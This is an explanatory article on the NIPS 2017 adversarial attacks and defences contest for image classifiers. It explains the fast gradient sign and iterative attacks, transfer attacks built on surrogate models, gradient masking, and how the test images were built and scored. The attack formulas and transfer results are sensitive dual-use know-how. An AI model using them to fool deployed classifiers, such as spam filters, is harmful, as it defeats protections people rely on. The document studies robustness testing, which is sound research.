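# The NIPS 2017 Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition: Design, Rules and Published Code

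## What was the competition, and why test robustness by contest?

The NIPS 2017 Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition was a machine-learning contest in fooling image classifiers and building ones that are hard to fool. Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio of Google Brain, an AI research group, organised it for the 2017 Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (abbreviated NIPS until 2018 and NeurIPS since). Teams uploaded their programs through Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests.

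The competition had three tracks. In the non-targeted attack track, teams wrote programs that alter a photograph so that an unknown classifier gives it any wrong label. In the targeted attack track, the program had to make the classifier give a particular wrong label, which the organisers supplied with each image. In the defence track, teams wrote classifiers meant to label the altered photographs correctly. The final round had 91 non-targeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), which the organisers wrote with several of the best-placed teams. The organisers ran the attacks against the defences on 5,000 images they had kept secret.

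### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually very slightly, so that a model makes a mistake on it. The best-known one comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They added a faint pattern of noise to a photograph of a panda that the network GoogLeNet had labelled correctly. The result still looks like the same panda to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled it a gibbon with very high confidence. The noise changed the red, green and blue values of each pixel by about one step on the scale of 0 to 255 that digital images normally use.

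The changes must be limited, because otherwise an attacker could paste in a picture of a gibbon. The competition used a perturbation limit, written ε (epsilon), which is the most that any colour value of any pixel may change. If ε is 16, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 104 to 136. Mathematicians call this an L∞ limit because it restricts the size of the largest change but not the number of changes, so an attacker may alter every pixel in the picture.

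The competition set ε between 4 and 16. The organisers had used the same ceiling in most of their experiments in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), because people see such changes as slight noise, if they see them at all. They also printed adversarial images on an office printer and photographed the prints with a phone, and a large fraction still fooled the classifier.

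Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such small changes matter using a linear classifier, which multiplies each colour value by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker raises each value by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative, every change increases the sum. With *n* values and weights of average size *m*, the sum increases by ε × *m* × *n*. A colour picture of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 values, so if the weights average 0.001 in size, changing each value by 1 moves the sum by 270. Random noise of the same strength changes the sum very little, because its effects mostly cancel out. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same method to work, and they derived an attack from this argument.

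### Two standard attacks

The attack is the fast gradient sign method. It uses two things that anyone who trains a neural network computes anyway. The first is the loss, *J*, a number that is high when the classifier does badly on an image *x* with the true label *y*. The second is the gradient of the loss, which gives, for each colour value, whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. The attack moves every value by the full ε in whichever direction makes the loss worse:

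$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

In an invented example, a pixel has red 120, green 200 and blue 64, the gradient at these values is +0.003, −0.0001 and +0.02, and ε is 8. The attack uses only the gradient's signs, so it adds 8 to red and blue and subtracts 8 from green, and the pixel becomes (128, 192, 72). Green changes as much as blue although its gradient is 200 times smaller. The program does this for all pixels at once and needs to compute the gradient only once.

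One large jump is crude, because the gradient at the starting point may be a poor guide to the loss eight steps away. In their 2016 paper Kurakin and colleagues therefore introduced the basic iterative method, which takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh before each:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{N+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_N + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x_N, y)\big)\big\}$$

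Here α is the size of one step, and Clip keeps each value within ε of the original image and within the range 0 to 255. The paper used α = 1 and set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which is ten when ε = 8. Suppose that in the invented pixel the signs for red and blue are always positive, while the sign for green is negative for the first three steps and positive afterwards. Red rises from 120 to 128 in eight steps, and clipping holds it there. Blue likewise stops at 72. Green falls to 197, then rises to 204. The final pixel is (128, 204, 72), with a higher green value than the original, whereas the fast method lowered it.

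Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio ran their attacks on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, against a standard classifier called Inception v3. The fast method roughly halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest ε they tried. Raising ε lowered accuracy almost no further until ε passed 32, by which point the noise was easy to see. The iterative method fooled the classifier more often, with finer changes.

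Both formulas describe non-targeted attacks. A targeted attack replaces the true label with the target label and subtracts the gradient term instead of adding it, so that each step makes the target label more likely. With enough steps, this almost always succeeds if the attacker has the model.

### What the attacker knows

That proviso matters a great deal, because computing a gradient requires the model's weights. Researchers distinguish three levels of knowledge:

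- In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can use the formulas above directly.
- In a query attack, the attacker cannot see the weights but can send inputs to the model and observe its answers.
- In a transfer attack, the attacker can neither inspect the model nor query it, and has to build the adversarial examples on other models.

The organisers' report calls the last two "black box", with and without probing. The competition asked for transfer attacks.

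Transfer attacks are possible because different classifiers tend to make the same mistakes. An attacker can train a surrogate model on similar data, or download one, then run a white-box attack on it and hope that the result also fools the target. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found that transferred attacks are weaker but still often succeed. They tested a single-step attack with ε at about 16 on 10,000 images. Inception v3 mislabelled 69.6% of the images when the attack used its own gradients, and 43.8% when the attack used those of a different network, Inception v4.

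An attacker who can query the target can do better by training the surrogate on the target's outputs. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describes surrogates built with only 800 queries each to commercial classification services. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples made on these surrogates, and Google's misclassified 88.94%.

### Adversarial training and gradient masking

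Adversarial training was probably the most popular defence in the research of the time. It generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier their correct labels. In an early test on handwritten digits, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy used it to cut a network's error rate on fast-gradient-sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they also trained networks on digits with random noise of the same strength. When the noise added or subtracted the full ε at each pixel, the error rate was still 86.2%, so the improvement depended on training with the worst changes rather than just any changes.

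However, a defence can make the gradient useless to an attacker without much changing which images the classifier gets wrong. This is called gradient masking, and some designers do it deliberately, for example by replacing smooth functions inside the network with hard thresholds so that the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. A white-box attack that follows the gradient then fails, which makes the defence look strong. But an attacker can compute changes to an image on a surrogate model, which has no such masking, and use them against the defended model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) demonstrates this with defensive distillation, a defence that stopped direct attacks on a model but not attacks computed on a surrogate.

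Adversarial training can produce the same effect by accident. Tramèr and his co-authors tested a version of Inception v3 that had been adversarially trained with a single-step attack. It mislabelled 26.6% of the images when they attacked it with its own gradients, and 36.3% when they used gradients from Inception v4. An attacker without access to the model could therefore do better than one who had its weights, which shows that the white-box attack was weak. Their explanation is that the training procedure equally rewards two ways of reducing the loss. The model can become hard to fool, or its loss can come to curve so sharply around each image that a single gradient step doesn't produce an effective attack.

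Tramèr and colleagues' remedy was ensemble adversarial training, in which some of the training examples come from other, fixed models. Training the classifier does not change those models' gradients, so it cannot make the examples weaker. One of the team's models won the first practice round of the competition.

### The organisers' case for a contest

Researchers in ordinary machine learning measure success by counting errors on held-back data, assuming that future data will look much the same. Kurakin and colleagues argue in the competition report that this fails against an adversary, who chooses the inputs and has every reason to choose unexpected ones. In practice, researchers who propose a defence also pick the attacks to test it with, so a good result may mean that the defence is strong or that the attacks were weak. Likewise, a high success rate for a new attack may only show that its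 inventor built the defence badly. Futurism's *Google’s AI Fight Club Will Train Systems to Defend Against Future Cyberattacks* (2017) quotes Goodfellow telling MIT Technology Review, around the launch, that this is why the subject is harder to study than conventional machine learning.

By spring 2017 there was good evidence that researchers' tests of their own defences were too easy. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten recently proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples, from seven papers, and broke all of them. Many failed even against an attacker who did not know a detector was present. For the white-box tests, Carlini and Wagner designed a loss function for each method. An attack designed against a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works, is called an adaptive attack.

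Kurakin and his collaborators had built the adversarially trained Inception v3 that Tramèr's group attacked. They had found that the stronger, multi-step attacks did not transfer reliably between models, and had concluded that their model should be safe from attackers without access to it. Kurakin then co-authored the paper that showed otherwise. Careful researchers could misjudge their own model, so it was reasonable to want other people to test it.

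A proof would establish robustness better than any test. In February, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, asked whether a completely effective defence could ever be expected. In June, a few weeks before the launch, the same two researchers (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, distinguished testing, where an engineer tries a system under several conditions and observes its behaviour, from verification, which aims at a guarantee. They attributed the limits of existing defences to the lack of verification. But nobody knew how to verify a large image classifier. Even with ε at only 4, each colour value has up to nine permitted settings, so a picture with 270,000 values has up to 9^270,000 permitted variants, far too many to try one by one. Mathematical guarantees had begun to appear for small changes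 to handwritten digits, but Tramèr and his co-authors wrote that stronger formal guarantees "appear out of reach" for images on the scale of ImageNet.

The organisers offered the contest as a middle ground between a proof and a test that a defence's proposer carries out alone. Independent teams build the attacks, other teams build the defences, and both want to win. The organisers grant that the outcome is less conclusive than a proof, but consider it a much better simulation of real security than the proposer's own test.

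The number of entries seems to have made the contest a better test of robustness. With 107 defences in the final round, an attack's result no longer depended on how well one researcher had reimplemented one rival method, and each defence could face up to 156 attacks from people with a reason to break it. But many of these attacks were alike. Akiba, a member of the team that came fourth in the non-targeted track, observes in *NIPS’17 Adversarial Learning Competition* that almost all the other teams computed gradients on the image repeatedly, as in the basic iterative method. A defence that coped with that family of attacks would look better than it was. The attackers also had no access to the rival defences, so they had little opportunity to tailor attacks to specific defences, as Carlini and Wagner had done to break earlier ones.

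The organisers also wanted to draw more researchers to the problem, according to *The NIPS ’17 Competition* (Escalera and Weimer, 2018), the official book of that year's contests. They expected machine-learning systems to become far more powerful and thought that vulnerability to adversarial examples could one day let someone take control of them, so they counted robustness to such examples as part of AI safety.

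### Calendar and setting

The contest was part of the conference's first official competition track. The track's chairs received 23 proposals and accepted five. The other four were about chatbots, classifying genetic mutations in cancer, teaching a simulated human body to run, and a quiz between computers and people. NIPS (2017) listed cash prizes of up to 10,000 dollars for two of these and computer hardware for a third. For the adversarial contest it listed "No monetary prizes", only a chance to give a talk or present a poster at the conference.

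That was apparently enough for Akiba's team at the Japanese company Preferred Networks, which began the work as a side project and towards the end spent almost all its working hours on it. Akiba was disappointed with fourth place.

The organisers announced the competition in May 2017 and opened it on 4 July. Three optional practice rounds, with deadlines on 1 August, 1 September and 15 September, let teams see how their programs performed before the final round. Final entries were due on 1 October. The results session took place on 8 December, and *Competition I* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2017) lists its running order. The computer scientist Dawn Song introduced the subject, and Kurakin and Goodfellow gave an overview of the contest. Members of a team from Tsinghua University, which had won all three tracks, then gave one talk on their attacks and another on their defence, and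 Cihang Xie presented the defence that came second.

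## Why did the attacks have to work against defences they could not see?

The organisers ran all the attacks first and then ran every defence on the altered images, so an attack could not inspect a defence or try out a change and see whether it worked. Each attack also produced only one altered version of each photograph, and every defence had to label that same version, according to the Tsinghua team's paper on the winning attacks, *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017).

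### What each side was given

An attack program received a batch of 100 photographs and the perturbation limit for that batch. In the targeted track it also received a target label for each photograph. It did not receive the true labels, so a non-targeted attack first had to estimate the label it was meant to steer the classifier away from. Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, ran an ordinary classifier on each photograph and used its prediction in place of the true label.

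A defence program received only the altered images and had to cope with any ε and any attack. However, all 100 images in a batch came from the same attack, so a defence could use the batch to infer something about that attack. *Kaggle NIPS Competitions 2017*, by the entrant toshi-k, describes a defence that used statistics from the whole batch to choose between two ways of labelling it, one meant for attacks built on a particular public network and the other for all remaining attacks. This defence came 23rd.

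The attacks had no access to the defences, but their developers had some idea of what they faced, because both sides could download the same trained classifiers, including several adversarially trained ones. Attackers used these as surrogate models, and defenders built their defences around them. Two of the four networks in the Tsinghua team's winning defence were also among the eight surrogates in its winning non-targeted attack.

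The most popular of these networks was the one Tramèr's group had used to win the first practice round. The group released it after that round, in a file whose name includes the date 18 August 2017, and any attacker could then compute gradients on it directly. Even so, most of the top defences in the final round were built on it.

The attackers could guess a good part of what they would face. The Tsinghua team chose its surrogates mainly by how likely defenders were to use them, according to *CAAD 2018* (Sharma, Le and Alzantot, 2018), a paper on a later contest with nearly identical rules. Sharma's team won both attack tracks in that contest. But attackers could not download whatever a defender had added to the public network. Cihang Xie's team, which came second in the defence track, randomly resized and padded each image before passing it to Tramèr's network, and the attackers did not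 know about this step.

Yerkebulan Berdibekov, who came fourth in the defence track, measured the effect of such an addition. He made adversarial examples with ε = 16 using four public adversarially trained networks. Tramèr's network mislabelled 94.4% of them. With a median filter in front, which replaces each colour value with the median of a two-by-two window, it mislabelled 30.6%. The attack had used the network's weights but not the filter. All his percentages are multiples of 1/160, so he probably tested only 160 images, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

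Defenders did not know which attacks were coming, so they had to build their own for practice. The Tsinghua team trained its defence on 14 kinds of attack, all with ε = 16, according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017). Most were iterative attacks on several models at once, which was a good guess because most of the other teams attacked in the same way.

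### What the development rounds could reveal

In each of the three practice rounds, the organisers ran and scored every program that teams had uploaded by the deadline, using the same procedure as in the final. They used the DEV set, which participants already had, so the rounds revealed nothing about the secret images.

Kurakin and colleagues do not list what the organisers published after each round, so the evidence here comes from the entrants. Teams evidently learned how they ranked, since Tramèr's group knew it had won the first round. They also seem to have seen each other's run times. Akiba recalls that other participants noticed his team before the competition ended because its attack ran about ten times faster than the rest.

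The organisers must also have released the result of each attack against each defence at some point, because a participant used such results to compute an alternative ranking in the style of PageRank, which gives more credit for beating strong opponents. It isn't clear whether these results were already available after the practice rounds. The programs themselves seem to have stayed private unless a team chose to publish its own, as Tramèr's did.

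A team could learn little from its score alone. It could change its surrogates and see at the next deadline whether its attack fooled more defences, but other teams had changed their defences too, so a better score might only mean that the defences were weaker. A team could do this three times in all. Detailed results would have been more useful, because an attacker could have seen which defences resisted its attack and used their scores against other attacks to guess how they were built.

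The best entries pulled further ahead of the organisers' sample programs from round to round, though the extra weeks of work may explain this as much as the feedback does. Berdibekov reports that entrants developed attacks with smoothed perturbations during the competition, and that these fooled defences that smooth the image, like his, up to 50–60% of the time. Attackers could therefore prepare for a common type of defence without having a copy of any particular one.

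### Why the organisers chose this design

One reason the organisers give for the contest is that adversarial examples are a security concern, because an adversary can use them even without access to the model. The organisers also wanted to test many attacks against many defences, and needed an efficient way to run other people's code, some of which might be malicious. Because no attack depended on any other program, they could spread the work over 100 cloud machines and keep each program in its own sealed container.

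The organisers do not say that any of this was why they ruled out queries. The explanation here is inferred, but at least the argument about computing time is hard to dispute. The rules allowed 500 seconds for each batch of 100 images, so an attack that used all its time needed almost seven hours for the 5,000 final images. Running 156 such attacks would take 45 machine-days, or less than half a day on 100 machines. An attack that adapts to its target has to start again for each defence. With 107 defences, that would take about 4,800 machine-days, or 48 days on 100 machines, not counting the time the defences need to answer queries.

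The organisers of a 2018 follow-up contest, in which attacks could query the defences, ran into this problem. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, calculate that 100 attacks, 100 defences, 200 images and 1,000 queries per image would have required two billion queries and up to 925 days of computing on one graphics processor. They reduced this to at most 82 days by testing all the entries on a few images, dropping the weaker half and repeating the process. As a result, most pairs of attack and defence were never tested on the full set of images.

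The 2017 design avoided that drawback and also made the defences easier to compare. They all labelled the same images, so any difference in their results against a given attack came from the defences. When an attack searches for a separate image for each defence, some of the difference may come from how well each search went.

The remaining reason is realism. Kurakin and his co-authors give the example of a spammer who uploads an image designed to get past a social network's filter. A spammer normally has no copy of the filter. Tramèr's group considers security against attackers who lack the model's weights a reasonable goal for systems in use, and more tractable than security against attackers who have them. Sharma and his co-authors also call the competition's setting realistic.

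This is only partly convincing, because a spammer can usually post an image, see whether it stays up, and try again. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018) argue in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, their proposal for the 2018 contest, that attacks which rely only on a system's final decisions are highly relevant in practice. The 2017 rules fit an attacker who gets a single attempt, or who would be caught if he made many.

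### How well the attacks transferred

Several entrants held back some models when building their attacks, then tested the attacks on those models. In the largest of these tests, Huang took 18,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception v3 labelled correctly, altered them with ε = 16 using seven surrogates, and measured how often various classifiers mislabelled the results.

| Classifier | Among the surrogates? | Wrong label |
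|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | yes | 96.7% |
| Inception ResNet v2 | yes | 92.3% |
| Inception v4 | no | 91.7% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble adversarially trained | yes | 87.4% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained | yes | 83.7% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarially trained (3 models) | no | 62.8% |
| Inception v3, ensemble adversarially trained (4 models) | no | 58.1% |

Against an ordinary classifier, Huang's attack succeeded almost as often without access to the model as with it. Against two adversarially trained classifiers, not having access lowered his success rate by 20 to 30 percentage points, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time. Both classifiers resembled his surrogates, with the same architecture as one and a similar training method to another, so a less familiar defence might have resisted the attack better. His results were similar with ε = 12 and somewhat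 worse with smaller values.

In Berdibekov's tests, an attack's success depended heavily on the choice of surrogates. His examples fooled Inception v4, which he had held out, 42.5% of the time when he built them on Inception v3 alone, 80.6% when he used seven ordinary networks, and only 21.9% when he used four adversarially trained ones. The examples built on the seven ordinary networks fooled Tramèr's adversarially trained network only 23.8% of the time. Combining five ordinary networks with the four adversarially trained ones was a compromise, and those examples fooled Inception v4 62.5% of the time.

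Targeted attacks hardly transferred between models. The team FatFingers, third in the targeted track, ran a ten-step attack on single models, using 1,000 images, and tested the resulting images on other single models. When the team attacked a model whose weights it had, the model usually gave the target label, even if it was adversarially trained. Other models almost never gave the target label, although the images did lower their accuracy.

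The Tsinghua team saw no targeted transfer either, so it stopped trying to fool unknown models. It used its computing time to run more steps against a few public networks that it expected the defences to use. This attack won the targeted track, with the defences assigning the target label in 40.2% of all cases. Because targeted attacks transferred so poorly, most of those hits presumably came from defences that used one of these networks and did little to the image before classifying it. Success in the targeted track therefore depended largely on guessing which public networks the defenders had used.

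Sharma and his co-authors later ran both versions of the Tsinghua attack on the 1,000 DEV images, with ε = 32, twice the 2017 maximum. They tested the resulting images on NASNet, an ordinary classifier that neither version used as a surrogate. The non-targeted version fooled NASNet 92.9% of the time. The targeted version made it choose the target label 0.52% of the time, even with 1,000 steps instead of the original 20. A random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 labels would match the target 0.1% of the time.

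The same fragility appeared even when the attacker had the network. The targeted attack succeeded on 96.4% of the images against Tramèr's network, which was one of its surrogates, but on only 0.84% against Xie's defence, which adds random resizing and padding in front of that network.

### Why a chosen label transfers so much worse

A classifier computes a score for each label and answers with the highest. Write $f_c(x')$ for the score of label *c* on the altered image $x'$, *y* for the true label and *t* for the target. The two kinds of attack succeed under these conditions:

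$$\text{non-targeted: } \max_{c \neq y} f_c(x') > f_y(x') \qquad\qquad \text{targeted: } f_t(x') > \max_{c \neq t} f_c(x')$$

With 1,000 labels, a targeted attack must make the classifier score one particular label above the other 999, whereas a non-targeted attack only has to make it score any wrong label above the true one.

Suppose an attacker wants a photograph of a panda to be classified as a teapot. The attack works on the surrogate network, where teapot scores 14, gibbon 7 and panda 6. On an unknown network, the same change to the image lowers panda from 12 to 6 and raises teapot from 0 to 4, while gibbon stays at 7. Both scores moved the way the attacker wanted, but gibbon is now the highest, so the network classifies the image as a gibbon. This result would earn a point for a non-targeted attack but not for a targeted one.

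Real attacks failed in much the same way. Huang tried to make his targeted attack more robust by randomly distorting the image at each step, which had helped in the non-targeted track. The success rate fell severely, even on models he had, and the classifier typically gave a wrong label other than the target. Sharma and colleagues explain that the direction towards the target label must carry over from one network to the next, which is a much stricter requirement than stopping the classifier from recognising a panda.

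Some wrong labels do carry over from one classifier to another. Akiba's team trained a network to produce non-targeted adversarial examples, and the classifiers labelled its images "jigsaw puzzle" almost regardless of what the photograph showed. The training could settle on any label that worked on all eight surrogates, whereas in the targeted track the organisers chose the label.

The near-zero rate also depended on the attack method, rather than being a fixed property of neural networks. Sharma's team smoothed the gradient with a Gaussian filter, which blurs it so that neighbouring pixels change in similar ways. With ten steps, this raised the targeted hit rate on NASNet from 0.12% to 29.6%, and adding random resizing and padding raised it to 45.9%. The team says it does not really understand why smoothing works so well. toshi-k had already smoothed gradients in 2017, but used smoothing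 very cautiously in the targeted track because it sometimes did harm there. The low rates of 2017 therefore reflect that year's methods and the smaller ε more than the defences' safety from targeted transfer.

### Was a test with transfer attacks too easy?

The most serious criticism came from the proposal for the 2018 contest, which Kurakin co-wrote. In it, Brendel and colleagues write that defending against the generic images of 2017 is "much simpler than becoming robust against model-specific attacks". They compare the problem to cryptography, where people trust a cipher because attempts to break that specific cipher have failed.

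Berdibekov's filter cut a network's error rate from 94.4% to 30.6% on images that weren't designed to get past it. An attacker who could query the defence would have noticed that the images were failing and changed them. Once they knew how the winning defence and Xie's worked, other researchers broke both. A high score in 2017 is good evidence that a defence resists images made to fool other models, but weak evidence of broader robustness.

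The best reply is that a white-box contest could have rewarded defences that merely hid their gradients. In an automated contest, nobody studies each of the 107 defences. The attack programs follow whatever gradient they get, and Brendel's group itself points out that gradient masking or a little added noise easily stops most attacks of this kind. Hiding gradients does not affect images computed on another model. A transfer test can overestimate a defence's strength but cannot underestimate it, because an attacker who knows the defence can always use the same images that fooled it in the test.

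The 2018 results give some support to both sides. Attacks could now query each model up to 1,000 times per image, but most of the winners still started from surrogates, so the skill that the 2017 contest rewarded remained useful. Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann, who won the non-targeted track, computed a direction of change on their own models and then used queries to find how far to go in that direction. *Guessing Smart* (2018), which describes the runner-up in the targeted track, reports that most winning attacks relied on transfer from large groups of adversarially trained models.

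The same paper reports that most winning defences used some form of ensemble adversarial training and that denoisers were "notably absent". A denoiser, which tries to remove the perturbation before classification, had won in 2017. The absence of denoisers in 2018 fits the criticism, but it doesn't prove that anyone tried one and failed, and the 2018 contest also used much smaller pictures and a different measure of how much a picture had been changed. Brendel and colleagues then attacked the three winning defences with full access to their weights. The defences were only slightly more robust than the baseline models, so most of their gains against limited attackers did not carry over to fully informed ones.

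Organisers can also test different levels of attacker knowledge separately. The *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes a contest to attack AI models for self-driving cars, with a separate phase and leaderboard for models known to the attackers.

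## How were the development and test images made?

The organisers also kept the photographs for the final round secret from both sides. Kurakin and colleagues list three requirements for the images. The set had to be large enough and the task hard enough to make the contest interesting. The task also had to be well known, so that teams could reuse existing classifiers and spend their time on attack and defence. Finally, the images had to be new, because teams might otherwise overfit by building programs that do well on those images but not on others.

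The ImageNet task, with its 1,000 labels and many published classifiers, met the first two requirements. But researchers had been testing those classifiers on the same 50,000 validation photographs for years, so the organisers kept ImageNet's labels and collected their own photographs.

### Collecting, labelling and releasing the images

The organisers gathered photographs that had never appeared in a public dataset, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier, and then checked the labels by hand. Checking a label is much less work than labelling from scratch, because a person only has to decide whether a picture shows, say, a geyser, instead of choosing among 1,000 labels.

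The organisers made two sets this way. They gave participants the DEV set of 1,000 images at the start and kept the FINAL set of 5,000 images to score the final round. The measured success rate of one attack against one defence has a margin of error of at most about 1.4 percentage points with 5,000 images, compared with up to 3 points with 1,000.

The organisers released the DEV set as a table of image addresses, with a script to download the photographs. Kaggle also hosted a copy, which its chief technology officer used in a beginner's guide, *Getting Started with the NIPS 2017 Adversarial Learning Challenges* (Hamner, 2017). The images are 299 by 299 pixels, the input size of Inception v3. They are PNG files, which store every colour value exactly. Saving the altered images as JPEGs would have weakened the attacks, because JPEG compression discards fine detail. Some researchers had proposed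 it as a defence for that reason.

For each DEV image, a table gives an identifier, the true label and a target class for targeted attacks. The targets in Hamner's examples look random: "meat loaf" for a panda, "pug" for a geyser and "safety pin" for a library. An attacker could therefore seldom rely on a photograph already resembling its target class.

Kurakin and colleagues do not say where they found the photographs, how they cropped them to squares or how they chose the targets. They also do not say how many people checked the labels or how many photographs they rejected. They mention a single pretrained classifier without naming it, whereas Sharma and colleagues, summarising the same account, mention several. It is also unclear whether the organisers split one pool of photographs at random into the DEV and FINAL sets. If they did not, DEV results would be a poorer guide to FINAL results.

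Accounts of the images' source also conflict. Tramèr and colleagues describe the competition images as a subset of ImageNet's test set, and say that the organisers deliberately chose easy ones. Kurakin and Goodfellow co-wrote both this account and the organisers' report. The report is more believable on the source, because it describes the construction step by step and explains why existing images were unsuitable. The Tsinghua team's *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* likewise calls the images "ImageNet-compatible" and says that the teams did not know them. "Subset of ImageNet" may just be loose wording, but Tramèr's group was certainly right that the images were easy.

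### Why classifiers found the images easy

The group's adversarially trained network correctly labelled 97.9% of the unaltered competition images, but only 79.8% of ImageNet's ordinary validation photographs. Tramèr and colleagues give the higher figure in their account of the first practice round, so they probably measured it on the DEV set. At this level of accuracy, chance could move a result on 1,000 images by about one percentage point, which is too little to explain the 18-point gap.

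The labelling method may explain most of the difference. Suppose the organisers began with 1,000 candidate photographs and a classifier that gets 78% right, as Inception v3 does on ImageNet. A person checks the labels, keeps the 780 photographs with correct ones and discards the other 220. The classifier is then right about every photograph in the set, because the ones it got wrong are gone. Other networks also do very well, because different networks tend to make the same mistakes. (The organisers could have corrected wrong labels instead of discarding the photographs, but they mention only checking them.)

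Hamner's guide provides a little more evidence. A Chinese translation reproduces the guide's output, which shows that Inception v3 labelled all 16 photographs in the first batch correctly. A model that was right 78% of the time would do this only about once in 50 tries.

The FINAL set must have been easy as well, because the winning defence labelled 95.3% of the attacked images correctly. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested a wide range of published classifiers on ImageNet's validation photographs, and the best labelled 82.9% correctly with no attack.

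A person checking a suggested label may also accept it when a different label fits equally well. For example, a photograph might show a teddy bear in a cradle, and ImageNet has labels for both. If the classifier suggested "teddy bear", the person would probably agree. A defence that answered "cradle" would then lose a point, and the attack would gain one, although the attack had not fooled the defence.

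For *SCOOTER*, a method for testing whether people notice that an image has been altered, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) selected their photographs more strictly. From ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, they removed those showing no ImageNet object or more than one, which left 39,394. They then took up to five photographs per label that the network they planned to attack classified correctly with high confidence. Finally, they inspected these by hand for watermarks, filters and visible noise, aiming to keep three per label. They decided against using the NIPS 2017 images, partly because some have watermarks or look edited. But they also wanted photographs that were easy for a network to classify, which is sensible for an attack experiment.

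### How easy images affect the scores

A non-targeted attack earned a point whenever a defence gave a wrong label, even if the defence would have mislabelled the original photograph too. An attack that only copied the images, like one of the organisers' samples, would therefore still earn some points. Against Tramèr's network, it would score 2.1% on the competition images but 20.2% on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

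Let *c* be a defence's accuracy on unaltered images and *s* the share of its correct answers that an attack turns into wrong ones. If we ignore the rare image that an attack happens to correct, the defence's error rate under attack is

$$E = (1 - c) + c \cdot s$$

If an attack makes Tramèr's network mislabel 30% of the competition images, where *c* is 0.979, then *s* is 28.5% and the attack caused nearly all the errors. At the same error rate on ordinary photographs, where *c* is 0.798, *s* is only 12.3%, because the network would have made most of those errors without the attack. The Tsinghua team avoided this problem in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* by using only photographs that all seven of its test networks classified correctly before any attack.

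Easy images also helped the non-targeted attacks, which had to estimate the true labels. A classifier's estimate was rarely wrong on the competition images, but would have been wrong about a fifth of the time on ordinary photographs. When the estimate is wrong, the attack pushes the image away from an incorrect label.

Easy images inflated the defences' scores. In the first practice round, Tramèr's network scored 95.3%, only 2.6 points below its accuracy on the unaltered images. It would have scored far lower on ordinary photographs, even if every attack had failed. Easy photographs are probably also harder to attack, because a classifier tends to score the correct label far above the others, and an attack has to close that gap within the same perturbation limit. A defence that scored 95% in this competition would therefore not necessarily label 95% of everyday photographs correctly under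 attack.

### What secrecy prevented

Keeping the images secret matters more in this kind of contest than in an ordinary accuracy test, because a defence that recognised the photographs would not need to be robust. If the organisers had used ImageNet's validation photographs, which anyone can download with their labels, a team could have stored a thumbnail of each photograph with its correct label and looked up the answers.

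Each pixel of a thumbnail is the average of a block of pixels in the full picture. If an attack changes no colour value by more than 16, the average cannot change by more than 16 either. The thumbnails of two different photographs will almost always differ by more than that somewhere. A defence program that stored labelled thumbnails could therefore match an altered image to its original and return the correct label. It would defeat practically every attack the rules allowed but be useless on any new photograph.

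An attacking team could have cheated in a similar way by spending weeks computing adversarial versions of known photographs, then submitting a program that looked them up. The limit of 500 seconds per batch would not have constrained that earlier computation, and the team would have known the true labels.

Both tricks were possible in the practice rounds, which used the DEV set, but those rounds did not count towards the ranking. For the 2018 contest, Brendel and colleagues planned to use secret images in the practice rounds too.

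Keeping the FINAL set secret also protected against unintentional overfitting. Teams had to choose settings such as the number of steps in an attack or the weight of each surrogate, and a team that picked whatever worked best on the DEV set might have fitted its choice to quirks of those 1,000 photographs. It would then have scored lower on the FINAL set. The DEV set was far too small for training a network, with an average of one photograph per label. The Tsinghua team trained its defence on altered versions of 20,000 photographs from ImageNet's training set.

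But using new photographs did not stop teams from tuning their programs to the public networks that both sides used. If a defence contained one of an attack's surrogates, the attack could exploit that network's weaknesses on new photographs as well as old ones.

### Did the images need to be new?

Recht and colleagues later tested how far results on ImageNet carried over to new photographs. They repeated the original collection process as closely as they could. They took photographs from the image-sharing site Flickr, with upload dates similar to ImageNet's, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to select the ones that showed a given object. The new test set had 10,000 photographs, ten for each label.

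Classifiers were typically 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on it. Inception v3's accuracy, for example, fell from 78.0% to 66.1%. Chance could account for about one point of the drop.

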